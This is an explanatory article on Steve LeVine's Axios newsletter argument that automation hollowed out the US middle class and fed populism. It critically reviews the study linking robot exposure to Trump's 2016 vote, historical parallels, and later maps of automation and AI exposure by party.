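# Steve LeVine on automation, inequality and populist backlash

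## LeVine's argument and the newsletter that carried it

Steve LeVine is a Washington journalist who edited Future, an email newsletter from the US news company Axios, from June 2017 to August 2019. In it he argued that automation, the use of machines or software to do work people had been paid to do, had been hollowing out the American middle class since about 1980. He said the losses fed populism, the politics of left or right that sets ordinary people against an elite accused of betraying them, and helped elect Donald Trump in 2016. He warned that worse could follow if governments did nothing before the next wave of automation. He drew most of his evidence from economists and other experts, above all Carl Frey, an economic historian at Oxford.

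LeVine came to the subject after 18 years as a foreign correspondent in the former Soviet Union, Pakistan and the Philippines, according to Talking Biz News, a site that covers business journalism. He also wrote books on Caspian oil, Putin's Russia and the race to build better batteries. He joined Axios from the business site Quartz and left in August 2019 to become editor at large at the publishing platform Medium, as Thompson reported in *Steve LeVine joins Medium* (2019). At Medium he founded The Mobilist, which covered batteries and electric vehicles. In 2021 he moved to The Information, a technology news site, where he edits The Electric, on much the same subjects.

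### A newsletter of quoted experts

LeVine had the outline of the argument before the first issue went out. In an email to Talking Biz News about the new job, he wrote that the coverage would begin with AI and robots and follow them into lost jobs and incomes, the opioid crisis, blighted cities and political turbulence in the US and Europe. Axios (2017) was more neutral in its official announcement, which promised readers leading experts' views on how to handle the change and named Walmart as launch sponsor. The newsletter began on June 4, 2017 as a weekly called Future of Work. By August 2018 it was called Future and came out twice a week, and Axios (2018) announced that it would publish five days a week from September, adding reporters Kaveh Waddell, on AI and robotics, and Erica Pandey, on e-commerce.

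Editions were short. One from July 2019 had five numbered items and ran to 1,368 words, which Axios called a five-minute read. A typical item opened with a claim, gave an expert's findings in a few bullet points, added a quotation or two and ended with a "bottom line". This format left little space to explain how researchers had reached their numbers or to present rival explanations.

LeVine seldom argued at length in his own name. His argument lies mostly in which experts he chose, how he ordered their findings and what he wrote to connect them. The estimates and forecasts belong to the people he quoted, whose claims were often more cautious than the text around them. Items by colleagues in the joint editions carry a credit such as "Erica writes", so the uncredited ones are most likely LeVine's.

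### From lost jobs to political anger

LeVine argues that as machines replace middle-income work, wages stall and inequality grows. In his account, a weak safety net leaves people alone with the loss, and they turn their anger against the political order. Without action, he argues, the next wave of automation will make all of this worse.

LeVine emphasized lost jobs from the first issue. In it, Axios (2017) quoted Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, on a middle class "getting hollowed out", and Larry Summers, the former Treasury secretary, who had told a colleague of LeVine's that automation had been a primary force behind this for a generation. Summers cited joblessness among men aged 25 to 54, which rose from 5% in 1968 to 15% in 2017. The overall unemployment rate was then only 4.3%, which seems to count against the thesis. McAfee addressed this a year later in a special edition on robots,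 where Axios (2018) quoted him as saying that America had a problem of job quality, not job quantity. The claim to test is therefore about jobs that support a middle-class life, so a low unemployment rate does not refute it.

The newsletter's evidence on wages was more mixed than its tone. In May 2018, Axios (2018) linked the anger of a self-described "forgotten" class to a study's finding that more than 40% of US households could not afford the basics of a middle-class life. But Axios (2019) acknowledged in LeVine's last edition that average real pay had been rising since 2015. LeVine responded that economists had expected faster growth in such a tight job market, and that many people were still working fewer hours than they wanted or in jobs below their skill level.

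*A source of populism*, published by Axios in April 2018, adds the safety net to the argument. Its full headline ends with "You are on your own", Edward Alden's description of what often happens to Americans who lose their work. Alden co-wrote *The Work Ahead* (2018), a report by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. The report found that unemployment insurance was too rigid and covered too few workers, and that retraining programmes fell short of the best foreign models.

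LeVine went further than this source, introducing automation as already "the subtext" for much of what ailed the West, including populist politics. Alden did say that the damage was visible in inequality and in falling living standards in one community after another, but his political claim was conditional. He said that failing to give most Americans better routes to well-paid work was "a recipe for political unrest". The Council's president, Richard Haass, likewise wrote that populism would grow if the country failed to respond. These are a task force's judgements, not measurements of what moved voters. The task force also wanted the US to adopt new technology faster and stay open to trade and immigration, which LeVine's short piece barely conveyed.

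LeVine relied on Frey to link hardship to politics. In Axios' *The anti-robot uprising is coming*, the lead item of April 18, 2018, Frey forecast popular resistance to robots and contrasted it with the riots of the industrial age, saying, "Now people have political rights and can vote against automation." The item offered three early signs: a draft study by Frey linking robots to Trump's vote, a Pew Research survey in which 72% of Americans said they were worried about automation, and the presidential candidacy of Andrew Yang, who campaigned on the threat from AI and robots. Worry is weak evidence of how people will vote, and Yang was only one candidate. Frey himself said he had no idea what form the resistance would take, so the headline implied much more certainty than he had expressed.

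The historical half of Frey's contrast has stronger support. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) describe attacks on machines in Britain, from a steam sawmill that sawyers burned down in 1768 to the Luddite risings of 1811–13. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in the Peninsula in 1808. They also cite Caprettini and Voth, who studied the "Captain Swing" riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, and found that riots were about 50% more likely in places that had adopted the machines. That is evidence that the machines themselves provoked unrest, at a time when most of the people they displaced could not vote.

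### The parallel with the Industrial Revolution

Besides the riots, LeVine took from Frey's history a pattern in which output grows for decades while ordinary pay lags behind. He devoted a special edition to it on July 15, 2019, after Frey published *The Technology Trap*. Axios (2019) reported that textile workers' wages in Britain grew by 12% between 1780 and 1840, while output per worker grew by 46%. The share of income going to the top 5% rose from 21% in 1759 to 37% in 1867.

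The word "textile" is doubtful because a longer version of the same item, Axios' *The future began four decades ago* (2019), applies the 12% to workers in general. Frey and his co-authors give 14% for British real wages as a whole and the same 46% for output. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out that hand weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, a loss that a rising average can hide.

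The American figures come from Frey's 2018 paper. Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* reports that between 1979 and 2013, productivity rose by 65% while hourly wages for 80% of the workforce rose by 8.2%. Frey and colleagues wrote "hourly compensation", which normally includes benefits as well as wages. They added that annual wages for the top 1% of earners grew by 153.6%. Axios also suggested that workers may have lost ground because they worked longer hours. That reasoning works for Britain, where hours rose by about 20% and wages by 14%, so that pay per hour fell, but not for the American figure, which is already per hour.

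LeVine closed the special edition with a memory of the start of the American half, which he saw in the 1980s as a young reporter based in West Virginia. Steelworkers in Weirton were buying their plant from National Steel in what he called a last, ill-fated attempt to save the old life, and the coal miners' union still went on strike, but with less intensity than before. "It turns out I was watching the future begin," he wrote. The memory explains why Frey's history appealed to him, but it doesn't show what caused the decline, and LeVine himself named soaring oil prices alongside automation. His figure of 6.6 million manufacturing jobs lost since 1979, a third of the total, doesn't show the cause either, because it measures the fall in employment from all causes.

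Frey and his co-authors wrote that the American path since the 1980s "almost exactly" mirrors Britain's first four industrial decades. But Britain's growth of 46% over sixty years is about 0.6% a year, while America's 65% over 34 years is about 1.5%, so Britain had much less new output to share. This is the main objection in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation.

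The economic historian Nicholas Crafts developed the point more carefully in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He accepts that earnings lagged behind output when measured by what workers could buy. Measured against the prices of what workers produced, however, wages roughly kept up with productivity, and labour's share of national income changed little. On this reading, wages grew slowly because technical progress was slow, not because owners captured the gains at workers' expense. Frey and colleagues, following the historian Robert Allen, hold instead that labour's share fell sharply and the profit share doubled. LeVine's parallel depends on their version, because his argument is about who received the gains. Both accounts are consistent with what happened to the weavers, and the parallel is stronger for a displaced trade than for a whole working class.

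### Machines that replace and machines that enable

The argument has to explain the period between Britain's bad decades and America's. LeVine wrote that from about 1920 until the 1970s, new technologies eliminated many jobs, but people moved from farms and crafts into better-paid work in car plants and other factories, and the middle class grew. Frey's explanation depends on the kind of technology. Worker-replacing technology does a worker's tasks, while worker-enabling technology makes the worker more productive at them or creates new work. LeVine's examples were the automatic elevator, which replaced the operator, and the telescope, which put no one out of a job. As output grows, workers lose bargaining power if new machines mostly replace them, but their pay can rise if the machines mostly enable them. The British precedent therefore applies today only to the extent that today's technology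 replaces workers.

A reviewer in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, thought the distinction between enabling and replacing technology was empty. If two people each make five widgets a day and a new tool enables one of them to make ten, the tool has also replaced the other. Worse, the reviewer argued, Frey infers the type of technology from the wage record, calling it replacing when wages fall and enabling when they rise, and then uses the type to explain the wages. The charge of circularity has force, since the twentieth century's good decades had plenty of replacing technology. Frey and colleagues mention telephone operators and longshoremen who lost their jobs to it. By their account, expanding manufacturing and more schooling opened better jobs elsewhere for most of those workers. The distinction is still usable for a particular task in a particular job,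 but it isn't enough to predict what will happen to wages across an economy.

The same reviewer also attributed the British misery to child labour. Early factory machines were simple enough for children to operate, and by the 1830s children made up about half of the textile workforce and cost far less than adults. The reviewer saw offshore factories and unskilled immigrants as today's counterpart, and thought robots mattered much less. LeVine reported the child labour too, as part of his account of mechanization. But if employers had been limited to hiring adults, some of the gains might have gone to the people whose trades the machines had destroyed.

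Optimists reply that industrialisation did raise wages in the end. Frey agrees, and *Automation and its enemies*, which he wrote with Rahbari, describes a transformation that benefited everyone over the long run. But he answers that the gains came too late for many of the workers it displaced. Profits and labour's share began to grow together only around 1840, some seventy years after James Watt's steam engine patent. By then, LeVine writes, most of the original rural artisans and their dependants were long dead. In Northamptonshire, where factory competition destroyed the local worsted cloth industry, former weavers crowded into farm labour at much lower pay, and the county felt the benefits only generations later. The prospect of gains for their great-grandchildren doesn't compensate people for losing their livelihoods or give them a reason to vote for patience.

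LeVine wrote that if the present age lasted as long as the British one, the US might face three more decades of sluggish wages and a shrinking middle class. One precedent cannot support such a timetable, and his own versions of it varied. In the first issue, he had described a six-decade lag after the Luddites, whom he placed in the 1820s.

### What the 47% estimate measured

The figure LeVine cited most often about future automation predated the newsletter. In 2013 Frey and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at "high risk" of automation over the next ten or twenty years, according to Pursuit's *New Oxford study reveals why Donald Trump won the 2016 US election*. LeVine called their paper probably the most influential in the debate and a main reason for the nervousness about robots in Western capitals.

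The 47% estimate was the share of jobs that machines could plausibly become technically able to do. Many people misread it as a forecast of 47% unemployment, and Frey began *The Technology Trap* partly in response, according to You On AI's *The Technology Trap (Frey)*. Such a job can survive if the machine costs more than the worker or if customers want a person. People who lose these jobs may find others, including kinds of work that do not yet exist.

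Axios sometimes overlooked the difference. In April 2018 LeVine wrote that AI "could swallow" 47% of jobs, and the special edition on robots that June presented one set of risk scores as a 97% chance that cashiers would lose their jobs. Such percentages also measure different things. Pandey's item in the July 2019 edition cited a Brookings Institution figure of around 40% for computer programmers. That figure measures automation potential, the share of their current tasks that existing technology could do. A programmer who hands over those tasks may keep the job and do more of the remaining ones.

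LeVine's list of coming machines has a similar weakness. Following Frey, he paired cashierless stores with 3.5 million US cashiers, Google's AI assistant with 2.2 million call-centre jobs, and self-driving vehicles with 3.5 million drivers. Those figures are total employment in each job, not estimates of job losses. By his last edition, in August 2019, LeVine was relying less on prediction. He wrote that "there is no 'future of work,'" only a painful transition already four decades old. He also quoted the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who called the balance between replacing workers and complementing them "a matter of choice" for firms and governments.

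## Did robots help elect Trump in 2016?

LeVine's claim that automation had already changed American politics rested mainly on one study of the 2016 election. The newsletter led with it on July 8, 2018, under the headline "The robot riot of 2016". Axios wrote that historians and economists had wondered for two years whether Western leaders should prepare for an upheaval like the French Revolution or 1930s fascism. The item is uncredited, so this comparison was most likely LeVine's. According to the item, Frey, Berger and Chen argued in the new paper that the 2016 election, and the decades of industrial automation before it, might be a signal of worse to come. The paper's narrower question was whether Trump gained more votes where industrial robots had spread faster.

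On its website, Axios ran the same item as *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* and included the researchers' warning that their findings "should be interpreted with care", which the email had left out. A year later, in an article with LeVine's byline, Axios called the fate of jobs in an age of robots "a core factor" in Trump's victory, without the earlier caution.

### How the study measured robots and votes

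The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts robots by country and industry, not by county. Frey and colleagues therefore had to estimate robot exposure, meaning how far robots had spread in a local labour market, from the mix of industries there. For each industry they took the number of robots added nationally per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015. They multiplied it by the industry's share of local jobs and added up the results:

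*Exposure = sum over all industries of (share of local jobs in 2011) × (robots added nationally per thousand workers, 2011–15)*

If a tenth of a place's jobs were in an industry that added eight robots per thousand workers, and the rest were in industries that added none, the place would score 0.8. The county average was 0.82. Two towns with the same mix of industries get the same score even if only one of them has bought any robots, so Axios was wrong to call the scores "local mechanization data". The measure also leaves out software, so it covers only part of what LeVine meant by automation.

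The researchers calculated exposure for 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market. They compared it with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote in 3,108 counties, from Mitt Romney's run in 2012 to Trump's in 2016. That share rose by 5.9 percentage points in the average county. Using the change rather than the level keeps places that always vote Republican from distorting the comparison.

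Without controls, each extra point of exposure was associated with a further 2.0 percentage points for Trump. But counties with more exposure also tended to be more rural and less educated, with higher unemployment. The researchers controlled for these differences and for age, race, sex and country of birth. They also controlled for the local share of manufacturing, the share of jobs that were routine or that firms could move abroad, and competition from Chinese imports. With all these controls, the estimate fell to 1.2 points. When they compared only counties within the same state, it fell to 0.5, about a quarter of the original figure, but was still statistically significant.

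Even a long list of controls can miss a local misfortune that hit the same places as robots did. To guard against this, Frey and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a stand-in for exposure that recent local events could not have influenced. They recalculated exposure using each area's industries in 1980 instead of 2011. With all the controls, this gave their preferred estimate of 1.3 points. They also tried an instrument based on the spread of robots in ten European countries, which local conditions in America could hardly have driven. With all the controls, this second instrument predicted American exposure too weakly to be useful, and it gave an estimate of 6.8 points with a standard error of 5.9.

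Using the 1980 figures cannot remove every other difference between car-making towns and other places. MIT Technology Review's *Why robots helped Donald Trump win* (2018) reported from Toledo, Ohio, where Jeeps are made and the number of robots rose from 702 in 2010 to 2,374 in 2015. Obama had won the surrounding county by two to one, and Clinton won it by much less. Toledo also depended on Chrysler and General Motors, which both went bankrupt in the recession and received bailouts that Obama supported. If gratitude for the bailouts raised Obama's vote in such places in 2012, part of the later swing to Trump came from that effect fading.

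Two findings weaken this objection. Frey and colleagues dropped the most exposed 5% of counties and found their basic estimates barely changed, so a few car towns do not produce the result. In remarks to the New York Times that MIT News reproduced, Acemoglu compared 2016 with 2008 instead of 2012. He said the swing to the Republicans was "quite a bit stronger" in the areas robots affected most, and that earlier presidential elections showed little sign of such an effect.

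### What it would have taken to change the result

Frey and colleagues then estimated how the election would have gone if robots had spread more slowly. They multiplied 1.3 points by an assumed reduction in each county's exposure, moved that share of the vote from Trump to Clinton, and added up the counties in each state. The table shows Trump's lead in percentage points, and negative numbers mean Clinton wins.

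| State (electoral votes) | Actual result | Exposure 10% lower | 75% lower | 95% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (16) | 0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin (10) | 0.76 | 0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Pennsylvania (20) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| **Electoral votes, Trump–Clinton** | 306–232 | 290–248 | 280–258 | 260–278 |

Clinton needed all three states to win. Their 46 electoral votes would have turned Trump's 306–232 victory into a 278–260 victory for her, but winning only Michigan and Wisconsin would have left her behind. The percentages refer to the growth in robots between 2011 and 2015, not the total number in use, so a 95% reduction means that hardly any robots were added in those years.

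Axios reported this correctly. It applied the 10% figure only to Michigan and wrote that Clinton would also have won the other two states if robots had "barely increased". A few weeks earlier, MIT Technology Review had quoted a much stronger result, that Clinton would have won all three states with 2% fewer robots. That figure comes from the draft that Frey and colleagues circulated in October 2017. They dropped it from the published paper, whose calculation rules it out.

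Because the calculation is proportional, the table also implies how large a reduction would have tipped each state to Clinton, which is about 5% in Michigan, 71% in Wisconsin and 94% in Pennsylvania. Even at 95%, her lead in Pennsylvania is only 0.01% of the vote, or several hundred ballots out of about six million. The estimate behind that lead is much less precise. It is 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.4, so the true effect could easily be 0.9, in which case Trump keeps both Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. At 0.5, the figure from the simpler comparison within states, Clinton still gains only Michigan. The study is fair evidence that robots tipped Michigan but weak evidence that they tipped the presidency.

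Neither claim would make robots the main reason people voted for Trump. He won the three states by a total of 77,744 votes. In an election that close, anything that shifted the margin there by three quarters of a point was enough to decide the result, and several unrelated influences can each do that. By the study's preferred estimate, average exposure to robots accounted for about 1.1 points of the 5.9-point swing in the average county, or less than a fifth. Exposure alone accounted for only 9% of the variation in the swing between counties. "Probably nobody voted for Trump just because of technology," MIT Technology Review concluded in its article on Toledo, which also described the loss of pensions, the use of temporary workers and the fading of community ties. LeVine's term "core factor" is too strong for a contribution of this size.

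### Chinese imports and the threat to status

Trump campaigned on trade, which gives it an obvious advantage over automation as an explanation. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that he "barely mentioned technology at all". At a metals recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, in June 2016, he accused politicians of moving American jobs, wealth and factories to Mexico and overseas. Voters also seem to react more strongly to job losses from trade than to the same losses from other causes. A 2020 study by Di Tella and Rodrik, summarized in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Perceptions of US Labor Market Trends*, found that trade shocks created more demand for protection than other shocks that eliminated as many jobs, and that the demand was stronger still when the work went to a developing country.

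Frey and colleagues answer that robot exposure and competition from Chinese imports affected largely different places. When they added Chinese imports, offshorable jobs and routine jobs to their controls, the robot estimate rose slightly, from 1.16 to 1.24, so trade probably doesn't account for the robot effect. The published results give no figure for the effect of imports on the vote, so we can't tell from them whether robots or imports mattered more.

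*Automation Trade and Political Outcomes*, which estimated the effects of automation and trade together in congressional elections between 2002 and 2010, supports trade as the explanation. It found evidence against the idea that automation increased far-right surges, and generally confirmed earlier results on imports by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi. However, those elections came before Trump, and the finding agrees with Acemoglu's remark that robots had little visible effect on earlier presidential votes. Robots had been spreading since the 1990s, so if they mattered in 2016, something about that year, perhaps the candidate, must have led people to vote over an old economic loss.

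*Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, by Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, sets out a cultural explanation made by several political scientists, which starts from white Americans' position as the country's dominant group. Diana Mutz argues that white Americans were hearing for the first time that they would soon be a minority. John Sides and colleagues argue that Trump's supporters feared less for their own jobs than for the jobs of people like them, which they thought other groups were taking. They also found that whites with a stronger racial identity underestimated economic growth under Obama. On this account, group loyalty can cause a sense of economic decline as well as result from it.

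This explains why people whose own finances had not changed might still want a radical leader, which a purely economic account cannot. The robot study offers some support for it. When Frey and colleagues added race, education, age and similar characteristics, they could account for 51% of the variation between counties, up from 35%, and the estimate for robots fell by a third. But people without degrees were also the most likely to lose work to robots, so a strong link between education and the vote is consistent with both explanations. County totals cannot show which is right, because they do not show which people changed their vote, or why.

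### Telling people about automation

In September 2019, experimental research by Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, lent support to the cultural side. Zhang ran three studies to test whether learning about automation would change people's political views. *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), a notice from the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for research on the internet and society, quotes the finding that greater awareness of automation did not reduce opposition to globalization or increase support for policies that would prepare workers for future disruption.

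Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* took this to mean that support for "populist Trumpian policies" might have less to do with economic anxiety than people often argued. Zhang told Axios that such anxiety "might not be the main driver" of support for Trump, and that people might instead feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers. This differed markedly from the newsletter's line a year earlier, but it didn't reflect a change of mind by LeVine, who had left in August. MIT News names Kaveh Waddell as the reporter.

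The inference goes further than Zhang's experiments, which tested how people respond to information about automation, not how they vote when a robot takes their job or holds down their pay. Axios reasoned that self-interested people would worry about machines once they knew the facts, so those who still worried about immigrants must have had other motives. But Axios also pointed out that it is hard to change anyone's mind, even with overwhelming evidence, so a belief that began with a lost job could be as hard to change as one that began with prejudice.

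Information about automation does change some economic views. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed the levels of taxation and government handouts they preferred. Fear of automation was also correlated with populist attitudes and voting intentions in their sample. This correlation doesn't show that fear causes populism, but it makes it harder to conclude from Zhang's work that the two have little to do with each other.

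### Blaming the wrong cause

In *Misattributed blame*, Nicole Wu argues that grievances against globalization have economic origins, but that those who lose out often blame the wrong thing and then demand policies that do them little good. In survey data from the 2016 election, she found that workers at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free trade and immigration. If workers blamed trade and immigration for losses caused by automation, robots could have helped Trump even if no voters were thinking about robots, and Zhang's results would be no surprise.

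Many people do recognize technology as a cause, however. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll of people aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work. In it, 35% gave the replacement of jobs by technology as a major or minor reason for being out of work, and 32% gave jobs going overseas. These results cast some doubt on the idea that workers routinely mistake one for the other, and on Frey and colleagues' own suggestion that many voters were unlikely to have recognized the true causes of their concerns.

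Baccini and colleagues tested how much the perceived cause of layoffs matters by giving 3,505 US citizens descriptions of layoffs caused by new technology, offshoring or an ordinary bankruptcy. Layoffs due to technology produced less demand for a populist response than layoffs due to offshoring. The researchers also asked people to guess who had lost their jobs. Compared with other respondents, white respondents thought offshoring hit more white workers, and those who believed this most strongly were the most likely to want a radical leader. The same belief about automation had no such effect.

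They argue this is because offshoring benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, foreign workers, while automation does not. They found a similar pattern in national election surveys. After layoffs, white Americans in jobs that firms could move abroad were more likely to hold populist attitudes than those in jobs that machines could do. Non-white Americans showed no such difference.

These results partly support the misattribution argument. They show that a worker who blames foreigners for a lost job is more open to populism than one who blames a machine, so a mistake about the cause could have political consequences. But Baccini and colleagues told people the cause, so they did not measure how often people get it wrong. The results also suggest that economic and cultural explanations are partly compatible, since the layoff causes the grievance and group identity affects whom people blame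 for it.

Baccini and colleagues note that many firms treat robots and offshoring as alternative ways to cut costs. If American manufacturers had bought no new robots after 2011, some might have sent the work abroad instead, which would probably have angered voters more. Frey and colleagues' calculation holds everything else constant, so it cannot account for this.

### Later research on robots and voting

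Later studies have mostly supported a link between robots and Trump's vote, while revising the explanation for it. Maria Petrova and three co-authors examined millions of résumés from 2000 to 2016. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Robots Damaged the American Dream*, they found that people in places with more robot exposure moved into better-paid jobs less often, including those outside manufacturing. Consumer spending fell by 2.5% for each additional robot per thousand workers. The researchers also linked robots to support for Trump, and found a stronger relationship between Trump's vote share and the family finances of younger people. These findings fit LeVine's argument better than a count of lost jobs would, because a stalled career can cause resentment even where unemployment is low.

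Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, found that Trump also made more visits to areas with higher robot exposure in October and November 2016. They found no such pattern for Clinton, or for Trump's visits over the whole period from July to November. Trump may have made the late visits because much of the Rust Belt was closely contested, and the researchers had no comparable data on visits in 2008 or 2012. Still, if Trump campaigned harder where robots had spread, some of the extra votes there may have come from the campaigning, with its message about trade, and not directly from the economic damage.

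Robots may also have changed who voted. Samila (2021) studied US counties between 2000 and 2016 and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout in presidential elections by 0.64 percentage points. Chinese imports did not lower turnout. Individuals whose jobs were at risk of automation were 15% more likely to abstain. Frey and colleagues measured only each party's share of the votes cast, which shifts towards Trump if former Democratic voters stay at home, so some of what Axios called a "robot riot" may have been people giving up on voting.

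## Regional decline and the changing map of exposure

Americans choose their president state by state and their House members district by district, so job losses too small to show in national figures can still change who governs. If machines took over 20,000 jobs spread evenly across the country, each of the 435 congressional districts would lose about 46. If all 20,000 were in one district, more than one worker in twenty there would lose their job. Local shops, house prices and tax revenue would suffer, even while the national economy grew. LeVine's argument depends on losses being concentrated in this way, because he was writing during one of the tightest job markets in decades.

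### Why struggling Americans stopped moving

People can escape a declining town by leaving it, as many farmers did in the Dust Bowl of the 1930s. In March 2019, LeVine reported in Axios' *For struggling Americans, nowhere to go* that migration between US states had fallen by 50% from 1991 to 2011 and was at its lowest since the government began tracking it in 1948. He thought the most convincing reason was that no "promised land" of relatively high wages remained for people to move to.

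LeVine based this on new work by David Autor, a labour economist at MIT. *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* (Autor, 2019) found that cities had lost the middle-skill jobs, mostly in factory production and clerical work, that once gave people without degrees a reason to go there. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Autor explained that factories had needed urban transport and clerks had to be near the professionals they worked for. According to VoxEU's summary of the research, *Work of the past, work of the future*, workers without degrees in 1970 were about 25 percentage points more likely to have middle-skill jobs in the densest areas than in thinly populated ones. By 2015 they were several points less likely to. They had also lost much of the extra pay they once earned in cities. Autor told LeVine that people who stayed where they were were "acting rationally".

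LeVine also asked other experts for their explanations:

- Joan Williams, of UC Hastings, said that families now had to find two better jobs, with enough extra pay to replace the free child and elder care they got at home.
- Daniel Shoag, of Case Western, blamed out-of-control housing markets, and thought the real change was in where people moved, not in how many did.
- Andrew Challenger, of the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, suggested that people were scared of big cities at a time of cultural division.
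- Mark Zandi, of Moody's Analytics, said that people could increasingly do a job from where they already lived.

LeVine himself added the internet, which leaves little mystery about life elsewhere.

He did not say which of these the evidence favoured, although the economists behind his 50% figure had already tested one of them. In *Understanding the long-run decline in interstate migration*, Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl report that data on individuals rule out the rise of two-earner households, and also the ageing of the population, as the cause. They argue instead that migration fell because occupations have become less tied to particular places and because people can now learn about a place without moving there first. In a 2012 version of the paper, they estimated that these two changes explain at least a third of the decline and possibly all of it.

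This account is less gloomy than LeVine's, since someone who avoids a bad move because of better information has lost nothing. The total flow of people between states is also about ten times the net flow, so most moves cancel out. The 50% fall is therefore mainly a fall in these offsetting moves, and doesn't show that workers are stuck in declining towns. Autor himself called his link between lost city jobs and lower mobility a "conjecture". It is plausible for people without degrees, but the national figure doesn't measure it.

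Autor's finding also complicates the idea that anger grows where middle-class jobs disappear. The loss he described was greatest in dense metropolitan areas, and big cities mostly vote Democratic. He attributed the growing political divide to city residents becoming younger, better educated, better paid and more diverse. A place can lose middle-skill jobs without turning to Trump if newcomers outvote the people who lost them.

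### The map in 2019

In January 2019, LeVine's colleague Erica Pandey wrote Axios' *Automation is set to hit the heartland the hardest*, based on a report by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which put a quarter of US jobs at high risk of automation. The five states with the largest shares, led by Indiana and Kentucky at 29%, had all voted for Trump in 2016, while the five with the smallest, led by New York and Maryland at 20%, had all voted for Clinton. In Jerauld County, South Dakota, the share was 53%. Pandey expected the counties hurt most by earlier disruption to suffer again, and the anger between city and country to deepen. But she also quoted Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute, who expected "mass redeployment" rather than mass unemployment.

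In March, *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* compared Brookings' estimates of automation potential with election results. LeVine reported the most striking result, that Republicans held 46 of the 50 congressional districts most exposed to automation and Democrats held all of the 50 least exposed. The averages were much closer. Existing technology could do 47.5% of work tasks in Republican districts and 44.7% in Democratic ones, a gap that Brookings called "modest but noticeable".

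The extremes look more dramatic because they leave out the middle, where most districts lie and both parties hold many seats. If each party's districts formed a bell curve around its average, with an assumed standard deviation of two points, about 46 of the 50 most exposed districts would be Republican and about 47 of the 50 least exposed would be Democratic. Yet a randomly chosen Democratic district would still be more exposed than a randomly chosen Republican one about one time in six.

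The comparison is weak evidence of a backlash for two other reasons. First, Brookings estimated what technology could do next and treated this as a sign of how insecure workers felt. It did not count the jobs lost since 1980, LeVine's main subject. Second, Brookings looked at which party held a district, not whether the district had changed its vote. Alabama's 4th district, one of the most exposed, had elected Republicans since the 1990s, so its 2018 vote needed no new explanation.

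Brookings acknowledged that no single factor decides how a place votes, and cited the economist Jed Kolko, who considered it nearly impossible to separate automation fully from education and other local conditions. It still concluded that automation appeared to be a "real" factor in voting, but its figures could not establish that.

### How AI changed the map

Seven years later, another Brookings analysis found almost the opposite pattern. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and that those 62 had 75% of the hundred counties' population. Trump carried the great majority of American counties that year, so 62 is far more than chance would produce, though the partisan split is less complete than in the 2019 lists.

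Some places moved from one end of the scale to the other. In 2019, the ten least exposed districts included one that covered much of Silicon Valley and six in and around New York City. In 2026, Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, and Manhattan were among the most exposed counties. This is mainly because the two analyses measured different things.

| | Brookings (2019) | Muro and colleagues (2026) |
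|---|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Share of current tasks that existing technology could do | How far AI can do, and is already doing, the work of local occupations |
| Basis | Assessments of occupations by Autor and McKinsey | Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude model |
| Jobs that raise the score | Factory, transport and lower-skill service work | Programming, marketing and other office work |
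| States with high scores | Indiana, Kentucky | Massachusetts, New York, California |
| Vote in the most exposed places | 46 of 50 districts Republican (House, 2018) | 62 of 100 counties Democratic (president, 2024) |

The 2026 score starts from Anthropic's estimates for each occupation. These give twice as much weight to a use of Claude when the model completes a task with little human input as when a person works through the task with it. Muro and colleagues then averaged the estimates for each county, weighting each occupation by the number of people it employs there. Like the robot scores, the result reflects a county's mix of jobs, not whether its employers use AI.

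An exposure score based on a chatbot will be high for people who work with text and code and low for people who work with their hands, regardless of what other machines can do. An Indiana factory worker whose job a robot could do in 2019 is no safer because programmers use Claude. The new map therefore adds a second group of exposed workers to the first.

Neither map shows that exposure affects how people vote. Muro and colleagues describe a correlation "without causality" and attribute it to where different occupations cluster. They say they aren't predicting immediate job losses in Democratic counties, and that older influences such as education clearly contribute to the Democratic vote. They also cite Antoniades and three co-authors, who found evidence that AI adoption creates jobs, attracts educated workers and benefits Democrats. If that is right, AI exposure has so far accompanied local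 growth, not the decline LeVine described.

Concern about AI also extends well beyond the exposed counties. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 53% of Republicans and 73% of independents said that the government should do more to regulate AI. Democrats said so at about the same rate as independents.

### The New York primaries

If insecure work leads to populism in general, AI should produce populism among office workers in Democratic cities, probably in a left-wing form. The New York primaries of June 23, 2026 looked to some like the first case of this. Three allies of Zohran Mamdani, the city's democratic socialist mayor, won Democratic nominations for the House (Associated Press, *Mamdani proves his power in New York House races*, 2026). They defeated two sitting members of Congress, Adriano Espaillat and Dan Goldman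 (Thrasher, *Mamdani-backed candidates win New York House primaries, oust 2 incumbents*, 2026).

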